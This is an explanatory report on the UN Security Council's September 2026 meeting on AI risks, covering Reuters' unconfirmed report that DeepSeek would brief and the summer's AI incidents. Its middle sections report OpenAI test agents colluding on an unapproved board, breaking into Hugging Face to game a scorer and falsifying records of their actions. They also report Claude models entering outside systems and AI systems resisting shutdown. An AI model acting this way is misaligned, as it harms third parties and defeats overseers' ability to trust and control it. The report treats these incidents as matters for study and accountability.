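# DeepSeek and the UN Security Council's September 2026 Meeting on AI Risks

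## What is a Security Council briefing, and who had given one on AI before?

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, held a high-level meeting on artificial intelligence. The day before, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was expected to brief the Council that week on the risks of AI. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the report for the technology site The Next Web in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, and named the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic as the other companies due to speak.

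*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report on the meeting by China's state news agency Xinhua, named four invited speakers: the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the four worked for a Chinese company, so the DeepSeek briefing is best treated as a plan that Reuters reported. How unusual the plan was depends on how the Council picks its speakers and who had already briefed it on AI.

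### How an outsider gets to speak

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and each can veto its substantive decisions. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The 15 members take turns as president for one calendar month each, in English alphabetical order.

The president mainly chairs the Council but has some freedom to choose subjects. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, the president approves the provisional agenda, runs the meetings and usually adds to the month's programme some events it considers important. The other members have to agree to the programme. Disputes over a meeting on Nicaragua in September 2018 and over Kosovo in February 2019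 kept the Council from adopting one on the first working day of those months.

Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each used this freedom to call a meeting on AI while holding the presidency. Each time, the subject came under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security" on the Council's formal agenda.

Before such a meeting, the country in the chair usually circulates a concept note, which sets out the meeting's purpose and questions for speakers, though they are free to talk about something else. The note goes out with a letter to the UN Secretary-General, often only days ahead. Britain's letter for the meeting of 18 July 2023 is dated 14 July, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). South Korea's letter in 2025 came six days before the meeting. In its note, as summarised in Security Council Report's *High-Level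 Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea asked which risks from the misuse of AI were most immediate and how the Council could address them with its existing tools and mandates. It also asked how member states could use AI to advance peace and security, and invited them to share good practice, including in military uses.

Two of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allow people from outside its membership to take part in meetings. Rule 37 covers states that do not sit on the Council. Rule 39 covers, in the United Nations' summary, "members of the Secretariat or other persons" whom the Council invites to supply information or give other assistance. The Council has used rule 39 to invite professors and company founders. António Costa, the president of the European Council, also spoke under it in September 2025, according to the United Nations page for that session.

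Inviting a speaker takes seconds. At the start of the 2025 meeting, South Korea's president proposed inviting the speakers on a list the members already had, and nobody objected. If a member does object, the Council can hold a procedural vote, which needs nine votes in favour and which no permanent member can veto. The speaker can lose that vote, so being listed on the official programme does not prove that someone spoke. In March 2018 such a vote stopped a briefing on Syria that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was about to give, and members had to arrange an informal meeting at short notice.

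A briefer is someone who goes through this procedure to inform the Council. Briefers normally speak near the beginning of the meeting, after the Secretary-General if he attends and before the members make their statements. A company that gives a briefing gets a few minutes to address ministers, and sometimes heads of state, and the UN keeps a verbatim record of what it says. Briefers have no vote or other say in what the Council decides.

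All this applies to formal meetings, but members also meet informally, and the format most open to outsiders is the Arria-formula meeting. It began in March 1992, when Jozo Zovko, a Bosnian Croat priest, contacted Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador and that month's Council president. Zovko wanted to give members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. No existing format allowed someone who was neither a UN official nor a state's representative to brief them privately, so Arria invited them to meet Zovko over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Arria-formula meetings now take place in conference rooms with interpreters, but they remain informal. Any member can call one without the others' agreement, and members who dislike the subject can stay away. Nobody keeps a written record, although most of the open meetings since August 2016 are on UN Web TV.

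### DeepSeek, open weights and loss of control

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China. The company became known worldwide in January 2025 for models that were capable, cheap and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to users. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded.

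AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which no one can direct, correct or stop an AI system any longer. This differs from what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer gives up control of the copies, but whoever runs a copy may still control it. Loss of control also differs from misuse, in which the system does what a person wants and that person wants something harmful.

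### The earlier meetings on AI

France's September 2026 meeting was at least the fourth formal Security Council meeting on AI, since Security Council Report counted the debate of September 2025 as the third. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrongly described it as the second time that AI had formally been on the Council's agenda, after a first debate in 2023. That count leaves out the meetings of December 2024 and September 2025. Omitting the 2025 debate is odd, because a Chinese vice foreign minister addressed it and the ministry published an account of his speech, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

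The 2023 guest list below comes from that meeting's official record, and the 2024 list comes from the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). The 2025 list comes from Security Council Report's preview and the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke at all three meetings.

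| Date | In the chair | Outside experts who briefed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom (James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary) | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States (Antony Blinken, Secretary of State) | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta and professor at New York University; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
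| 24 September 2025 | South Korea (Lee Jae-myung, President) | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and the non-profit LawZero; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |

Two of these six people, Clark and LeCun, worked for companies that build AI models, and one, Zeng, came from a Chinese state research academy. None came from a Chinese company, so DeepSeek would have been the first to brief the Council on AI. This is a fairly narrow distinction, because an AI company and a Chinese scientist had both briefed the Council at its first meeting on the subject, and Meta, which also develops open-weight models, had already sent LeCun.

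The comparison also holds only for formal meetings devoted to AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions two informal Arria-formula meetings on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, and Greece, France and South Korea organised the other in April 2025. China held an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. These meetings have no written record, so it is much harder to say who has spoken at them.

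#### July 2023: the runaway horse

Guterres thanked Britain for convening the Council's first debate on AI and welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern the technology, based on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. He expected this to be hard because powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

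Clark, the co-founder of an AI company, agreed that governments could not leave the development of AI to private firms alone. But Clark said governments were badly placed to supervise it, because no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety flaws, so the firms knew more about their products than any government did. Clark wanted states to invest in testing first, because rules that nobody could check against measurements would fail and might end with the firms capturing their regulators.

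Zeng, who presented the speech as a personal view, told the Council that existing AI systems were tools for processing information, had no real understanding, and should not make decisions for people. Zeng also warned that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, because humans had not found a way to protect themselves from a system that exploits their weaknesses. Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, where experts could reach agreement more easily than diplomats.

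The best-known line of the Security Council's first meeting on AI came from China's ambassador, Zhang Jun. In the English translation in the UN record, Zhang called for principles that would keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) rendered this as a "runaway horse", and that version stuck. Zhang also said that humankind should keep the ability to press a pause button at critical moments, and that leading technology companies should set up clear lines of accountability and avoid developing risky technologies that might do serious harm. In the same speech, Zhang complained about American-led restrictions, accusing "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony by forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the progress of others.

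The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, responded with a similar criticism but named no one, saying that no member state should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people. Brazil's ambassador read out a paragraph that ChatGPT had written, then argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology, that the Council should not treat it chiefly as a security problem, and that the General Assembly was the better place for a long-term discussion.

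#### December 2024: the case for open models

LeCun used the second meeting to argue for open models, the kind that would make DeepSeek famous a month later. He said that everyone's "digital diet" would soon pass through AI systems, and that many governments would never accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read. He argued that the underlying models therefore had to be free and open, so that people everywhere could adapt them to their own languages and values. (He called such models "open source", but his main example, Meta's Llama, was open-weight in the sense given above.) According to LeCun, users had downloaded Llama 650 million times since mid-2023 and had published 85,000 models derived from it. He asked governments to align their regulations so that nothing hindered the development and release of such models.

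LeCun was relaxed about safety. He said that models needed rigorous testing, but that open platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones and there was no evidence that the AI of 2024 posed an existential risk. He expected machines to surpass human intellect at some point, probably over the next decade or two, and then to do people's bidding within "guardrails" that would work somewhat like inviolable laws for humans. He did not explain to the Council how anyone would build these guardrails, though much of his argument depends on them. If they fail in a model whose weights are on thousands of private machines, the developer cannot recall the copies.

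Li said that training the largest models took so much computing power and data that a few corporations and countries did most of the work, and called for public investment and an international research institute so that more could take part. Blinken, speaking for the United States, said the Council would have to help set, update and "eventually enforce international norms on AI".

#### September 2025: control, and who should exercise it

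South Korea made its meeting an open debate, a format in which states outside the Council can also ask to speak. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcript and got several names wrong (Bengio appears at one point as "Joshua Vencio"), so the exact wording may be unreliable, though the substance is clear enough.

Bengio told the Council that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and harm nobody. He named three dangers for international security: a concentration of power in a few companies or countries, malicious use such as help with biological weapons, and, at the extreme, an irreversible loss of control over AI. He argued that states should plan for loss of control even if its probability was small.

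Bengio contradicted what LeCun had told the Council nine months earlier. Both expected machines to overtake humans, but LeCun assumed engineers would know how to keep such machines obedient, while Bengio said nobody could yet do this reliably even with existing systems. Bengio had the stronger case on that question because he drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts that sets out where they agree and disagree, while LeCun had offered an analogy with laws. The five-to-ten-year estimate is less certain, and Bengio presented it as an extrapolation from past trends.

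Bengio also said that countries that do not trust each other will want proof that the others are keeping to any agreement. He said researchers therefore need to develop technical ways to verify compliance, in hardware and software, as they once did for nuclear arms. Choi, the other briefer, called for smaller models that learn from less data, so that researchers outside a few rich companies could build them.

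The governments then disagreed about who should control AI. Ma Zhaoxu, the Chinese vice foreign minister, called the Council's part in managing such risks indispensable. He wanted AI to stay under human control and the UN to play the central role in governing it, and he condemned technological barriers much as Zhang Jun had in 2023. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and listed a fixation on "so-called existential risk" among the dangers to progress. Nine months earlier, Blinken had talked of enforcing international norms while serving as Council president. Russia's representative doubted that AI as a general topic belonged in the Council, and objected that Western states were over-represented there.

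## What was reported about DeepSeek, and did it speak?

A single news story, the Reuters exclusive of Tuesday 22 September, links DeepSeek to the September 2026 meeting. The company almost certainly did not speak. It is much harder to establish whether anyone had invited it and, if so, how it replied.

### Tuesday: two sources and a warning

Part of the guest list was already public by then. Dunya News' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council next week* (2026), published on 19 September, cited an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Altman, the company's chief executive, would brief the Council in person. For DeepSeek, Reuters cited only its two unnamed sources and no spokesperson.

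Stanciuc gives the fullest retelling of the Reuters story. One of Reuters' two sources said that DeepSeek and several other Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had been invited to speak. The source did not expect DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to go himself, and warned that the plans could still change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' requests for comment.

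Reuters cited both sources for the claim that DeepSeek would speak, but only one for the wider round of invitations, and that source warned that everything might change. Moonshot was reported only as invited, and neither source is on record as expecting it to speak. If Liang was staying away, somebody else had to speak for DeepSeek in front of foreign ministers the next day, and none of the retellings names that person.

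### How the cautions got lost

Reuters was careful to attribute the claim, and the web address of its story includes the words "sources say". The on-page headline of Stanciuc's article on The Next Web kept part of this attribution, ending with "Reuters reports". The shorter headline that the site supplies for search results and social media omits those words, but the one-sentence summary with it credits Reuters and its two sources.

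About eighty minutes later, the Pakistani newspaper The News International went further. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) named no source in its headline, and its opening sentence stated that DeepSeek, "along with other domestic peers" such as Moonshot, had been invited to make statements and brief the Council. This merged the two claims and presented one person's remark about invitations as a settled fact about several companies.

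In China, too, a headline could be more definite than the article beneath it. The headline of *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), from 红星新闻 (Red Star News), said that AI giants from China and the United States had been invited to attend. The text attributed the invitations to one person familiar with the matter, and added that Liang had no plans to attend and that the arrangements were not final. The reporter had also checked the Council's published schedule, which listed the event as its 10228th meeting.

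The Global Times published its English-language article at 9:11 p.m. Beijing time on 23 September, four and a half hours after Red Star News. Its headline attributed the news to a "report", and Zhang credited Reuters in the first sentence but left out all the cautions: that the sources were anonymous, the companies had not commented, Liang was not expected to attend and the plans might change. Zhang also wrote that representatives of both DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to brief the Council. In the versions by Stanciuc and Red Star News, Reuters' sources said this only about DeepSeek.

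Zhang took the rest of the line-up from the American broadcaster CNBC, which had reported that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face would take part. Zhang's list of five companies, two of them Chinese, therefore combined two reports.

Most of the article was about what the invitation meant. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, told the paper that it might reflect a broader recognition that governing AI requires all the major technology players, from China, the United States, Europe and the Global South. Chen Jing, of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, said the participation of Chinese companies showed that no country could govern AI risks alone any longer. Chen suggested that the UN could host shared services for reporting vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from China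 and Western countries. Zhang also mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had released on 14 September, and a foreign ministry statement the next day supporting the UN as the main channel for governing AI. To a Global Times reader, the invitation would have looked like another sign that China was a responsible AI power.

Liu's point partly holds even though DeepSeek was absent. If France, which chaired the meeting, did ask Chinese companies to speak, it presumably thought they belonged in the discussion. Chen's point is harder to defend, because Chen drew conclusions from participation that had not yet happened.

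### Wednesday: four names

Reuters had already published a different list when the Global Times article appeared. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters preview of the meeting as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, timestamped 13:32. If that is Israeli time, the preview came out more than two and a half hours before Zhang's article. It listed Altman, Amodei and Delangue as the executives due to brief the Council, and Yoshua Bengio as the fourth speaker. This version did not mention DeepSeek or Moonshot, or explain what had become of the previous day's exclusive. BNN Bloomberg's version, *AI leaders to brief UN* (2026), went online at 11:00 New York time and named the same three companies.

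In the retellings of Tuesday's story, the only American companies were OpenAI and Anthropic. Within a day, Hugging Face had appeared on the list and DeepSeek had disappeared from it. Nothing in the reporting connects the two changes, and Reuters may not have known about Delangue on Tuesday.

The reports published during and after the meeting match the preview. Stanciuc (2026), who had relayed the news a day earlier that DeepSeek would be there, wrote that afternoon in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio briefed the Council alongside Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Reuters' report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), opened with executives from three leading AI companies. The Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), also had three company heads speaking,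 and named them as Altman, Amodei and Delangue, who spoke over a "glitchy remote connection". The News International, a Pakistani newspaper that had announced DeepSeek's briefing on Tuesday, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face in its Thursday report, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

These reports come from only two Western news agencies. The Jerusalem Post and BNN Bloomberg both carried Reuters, and ABC News carried AP. The two agencies' accounts agree with each other and with that of a third agency, China's Xinhua.

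Xinhua's coverage is the strongest evidence that DeepSeek did not speak. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes speeches by Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue and no one else. In the agency's Chinese-language report, 尚 and 谭 wrote that the same four people had spoken by invitation, and named China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, as the country's representative at the meeting. Neither article mentions DeepSeek or Moonshot. China's state news agency was less likely than an American journalist to leave out a short statement from a Chinese company. If DeepSeek had spoken, Xinhua would very probably have led with it, especially since a state-run newspaper had presented the invitation as a mark of the country's standing the day before.

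Bengio, one of the four, also published the text of his speech, dated the day of the meeting, as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. This confirms first-hand that he spoke, but not who else did. The verbatim record of the 10228th meeting, which names every speaker, and the UN press release on the meeting would settle the whole list. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by the Center on International Cooperation, a New York University research centre, links to the press release. The conclusion that DeepSeek did not speak rests instead on reports from three news agencies. The official record could still overturn it, but that would be surprising, because all three agencies would have had to miss the same speaker.

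### Invitation, reply and attendance

The evidence is weaker on what happened before the meeting. DeepSeek probably received some kind of invitation. One source told Reuters that it had, and another expected the company to speak, which would make little sense without an invitation. But both sources were anonymous, and neither France nor DeepSeek is on record confirming it. The accurate details elsewhere in Tuesday's story add little to these two sources' credibility because they came from other people. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters about Altman's appearance, and diplomats told it about Anthropic's presence. The Global Times commentators don't support the claim either, since they were reacting to the Reuters story and didn't claim independent knowledge.

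The retellings also disagree about timing. Stanciuc wrote that the invitations had already gone out, while Red Star News wrote that the Chinese companies would receive them. This may be no more than loose translation. If not, the invitations were planned but still unsent on the eve of the meeting.

The reports are hard to reconcile partly because "invited" can mean two things at the Security Council. The country holding the presidency approaches possible speakers in the days or weeks before a meeting, and the Council formally invites those on the final list, under rule 39, when the meeting opens. Reuters' sources spoke the day before, so they can only have meant the first kind of invitation. The four briefers whom Xinhua called invited speakers had also received the second. France could easily have approached DeepSeek without the company reaching the final list, in which case Reuters on Tuesday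 and Xinhua on Thursday were both right. The verbatim record shows only the formal invitations, so France or the companies would have to say whether there was an earlier approach.

The evidence is too weak to show whether DeepSeek accepted or declined the invitation. The two sources expected it to speak, which suggests that they had heard something encouraging. The remark about Liang could mean that the company was choosing somebody else to send, but it fits just as well with a company that had not yet decided. DeepSeek did not reply to the one news agency known to have asked. There is even less evidence about Moonshot, because Reuters' source said only that it had been invited.

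There is also no evidence on whether anyone from either company was in the room. Delangue addressed the Council by video link without being in the chamber, and people can listen from the public gallery without appearing in any report. News agencies name the speakers and the most important ministers but rarely anyone else present, so the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the companies didn't attend than that they didn't speak. Headlines in the Global Times and Red Star News said the Chinese companies were invited to "attend", but both articles appeared before the meeting began, so they don't show who was there.

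Delangue briefed the Council by video link, so a company did not need to send anyone to New York to brief it that day. Liang's decision to stay away, if he made one, therefore cannot explain DeepSeek's absence by itself.

No report gives a reason for that absence. None says that DeepSeek declined the invitation, that France withdrew it or that a Council member objected. The closest thing to an explanation is a warning from Reuters' source, before the event, that the plans could change. The retellings do not say who might change them or why.

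## Why did France bring the loss of control over AI to the Council?

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister who chaired the meeting, explained France's decision five weeks later in an essay for the magazine Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that models made by OpenAI and Anthropic had caused particularly serious accidents in the summer of 2026, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. France judged the risk grave enough for the Council to take up. Barrot added that it would be naive to assume governments had heard about every incident.

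Because of these accidents, Barrot decided to summon Altman, Amodei and Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's models. They are three of the four names on the guest list. ("Summon" is Barrot's word, though the Council only invites its briefers.) Neither set of accidents involved a DeepSeek model. If France did approach DeepSeek, it presumably had a wider reason, such as wanting Chinese developers in a discussion of risks their own models might one day pose.

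### Two dangers in one concept note

France's concept note highlighted malicious use of AI and loss of control over advanced models, according to Stanciuc's summary from the day before the meeting. Kilani (2026) reported in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l'intelligence artificielle* that France's UN ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Council in November that France had organised the meeting to discuss the malicious use of frontier models and the possible loss of control over them.

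The two dangers need different responses. States have long experience of pursuing people who want to do harm. When people lose control of a system, there may be no culprit to pursue, and safety depends on whether the developer understands what it has built. Barrot's main point from the chair concerned this second danger. 尚 and 谭 reported him saying that AI's capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

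An unnamed European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI slipping out of control in ways that affect international security or the security of individual states. The diplomat argued that such issues "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and said the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war.

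The mention of war matters to this argument because the police and the courts normally deal with software that damages a company. Russia had objected in 2025 that AI as a general topic did not belong in the Council, and Brazil had made a similar point in 2023. A war that no government chose would clearly belong there, but that case is hypothetical, and nothing that happened in the summer of 2026 came close to it.

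The meeting was also less new than some descriptions suggest. Stanciuc's report on the day cited Security Council Report as calling it the Council's first meeting focused specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That describes the agenda fairly, since earlier meetings had dealt with AI in general, including its benefits. But Bengio had already warned the Council about loss of control in 2025, according to the United Nations' press release for that debate, *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Members had also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Le Grand Continent's introduction to Barrot's essay said the Council had summoned the masters of OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time. That is true of the two chief executives, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack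 Clark had briefed the Council in 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of the accidents began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks.

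*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. By 13 July these agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

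Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from its own records. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action came early on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. Press reports usually give the attack's length as five days, but Hugging Face has since corrected it to about four and a half, of which about two and a half were inside its systems.

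Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account, so their large number can give the wrong impression. Hugging Face found little comfort in this, pointing out that AI agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones much faster, while leaving defenders with far more evidence to interpret.

#### The harm

The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, which matters because a hidden change to a popular model could have spread to many people. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It rebuilt the affected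 machines, replaced credentials, advised users to replace theirs and reported the matter to law enforcement.

When Hugging Face published this, three days after the attack ended, it did not know whose AI was responsible. It thought the attacker might be a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight model without any. The attack turned out to come from a leading American developer's own test. Of the summer's events, Hugging Face's inability to identify its attacker, despite its expertise, best supports the European diplomat's argument. A ministry or grid operator in the same position, during a crisis between two states, might well suspect the rival government.

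The defenders also used an open-weight model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

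#### The motive

Barrot wrote that the models had broken in to steal the answers to their exercise. Wijk and colleagues differed slightly, concluding that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scorer into passing them anyway.

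The motives described here are the reasons that the agents wrote down while working, which the investigators could read. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board in the main phase of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage that a reader quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the investigation on the discussion forum LessWrong.

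Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. The agent that coordinated much of this work often assigned another agent to recruit volunteers, and the recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. The group was a small-scale version of the diplomat's interacting algorithms, although all of these agents belonged to one company and none served a state.

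At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the team examined contained successful falsifications, all small. In every case the team saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. According to Stanciuc, Bengio said in his speech that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. This is broadly right, but listeners could easily have thought the agents were hiding it from people.

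Whether this amounts to loss of control depends on how strictly one uses the term. OpenAI's agents acted for days in ways that nobody had asked for, which is evidence that a developer can fail to direct and contain its agents. But Hugging Face did shut them out, so the incident is not an example of a system that nobody could stop.

### RubyGems and Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May 2026 at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Stanciuc mentions it in one sentence and does not say what damage it did or why the agents acted. Barrot did not include it among the accidents that led France to call the meeting. Because OpenAI's agents had already been involved in an incident at an outside service, the July break-in is harder to dismiss as a freak event.

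Anthropic had reported four cases by the time of the meeting. In each, according to Stanciuc, Claude models reached third parties' real systems during tests similar to OpenAI's. Barrot gave a more dramatic account, writing that several versions of Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access.

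### The September argument about pace

By September the incidents had become part of a public argument about how fast AI should advance. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on things the technology must never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A week later a French diplomatic source announced the Council meeting. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026) linked the news to growing worry about the most advanced systems.

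Amodei asked AI companies that month to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, supported the idea, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, according to Stanciuc. Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed even though they compete fiercely with one another.

The call was for a slower pace, and nobody had stopped work. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that Amodei and Altman were both still pursuing advances in their own AI, and that both wanted the United States and China to discuss safeguards. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and someone else would then build the most advanced models. Bengio did not accept this argument and told the Council that the race resulted from the companies' own choices and that they could slow down.

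The Secretary-General and the United States, the Council's most powerful member, also openly disagreed about the subject France had picked. Guterres told reporters on 16 September that national measures were essential but that the world could not do without global coordination, according to Euractiv's *Sam Altman von OpenAI wird nächste Woche vor dem UN-Sicherheitsrat berichten*. President Trump maintained that existing safeguards were sufficient, and in his General Assembly speech the day before the meeting he rejected global control of AI.

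### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people reasonably suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them sound powerful. Customers and investors may well take a warning of catastrophe as a sign that a product is very capable, and strict rules can benefit large companies that can afford to comply with them. The chief executives who briefed the Council all had money at stake. Even Delangue, whose company was the victim, had a deal to sell it to the chipmaker Nvidia.

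According to Stanciuc, Bengio acknowledged in the Council that many people saw the warnings as a marketing stunt, but replied that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. His reply is largely correct for the Hugging Face attack.

The first public evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which published its disclosure before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it can hardly have been advertising OpenAI's models. Hugging Face did have an interest in advising others to keep a capable model they can run on their own computers, because it runs a platform for sharing such models. But it had no obvious reason to invent an intrusion that exposed its own weaknesses.

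Wijk and colleagues then examined the attacker's side. They took no payment from OpenAI, and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done. But their independence was limited. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to the company's feedback. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's own report, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure was outside their scope.

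One reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, if necessary by law. The criticism is good, but it gives little support to the marketing theory, because a company that can edit a report about its own failure will usually want the failure to look smaller. If OpenAI's influence distorted the account, the failure was probably worse than the published version suggests.

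The falsified records are a more awkward problem because the investigators relied on records of the same kind. The investigators found only small falsifications, and their conclusions about motive rest mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which the agents seemed uninterested in disguising. Hugging Face's logs independently confirm that the attack took place, but the figures for the number of agents involved come only from OpenAI's side.

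Bengio's reply is much weaker for the other incidents because OpenAI's confirmation about RubyGems and Anthropic's report of its four cases are the companies' own statements. These admissions of failure are more believable than boasts, but Stanciuc mentions no outside check on them.

The companies' larger warnings are about the future, so investigating a past incident cannot confirm them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators gave the personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Some evidence from outside the companies supports taking the larger warnings seriously. Scientists advising the United Nations found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. These scientists presumably belong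 to the Scientific Panel that Bengio co-chairs, so their finding is independent of the companies but not of Bengio. Euractiv reported that some employees of large AI developers had also resigned over the risks, which suggests that their concern was not marketing.

METR wants outsiders to investigate future incidents in much greater depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

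## What did the speakers ask for, and how did governments answer?

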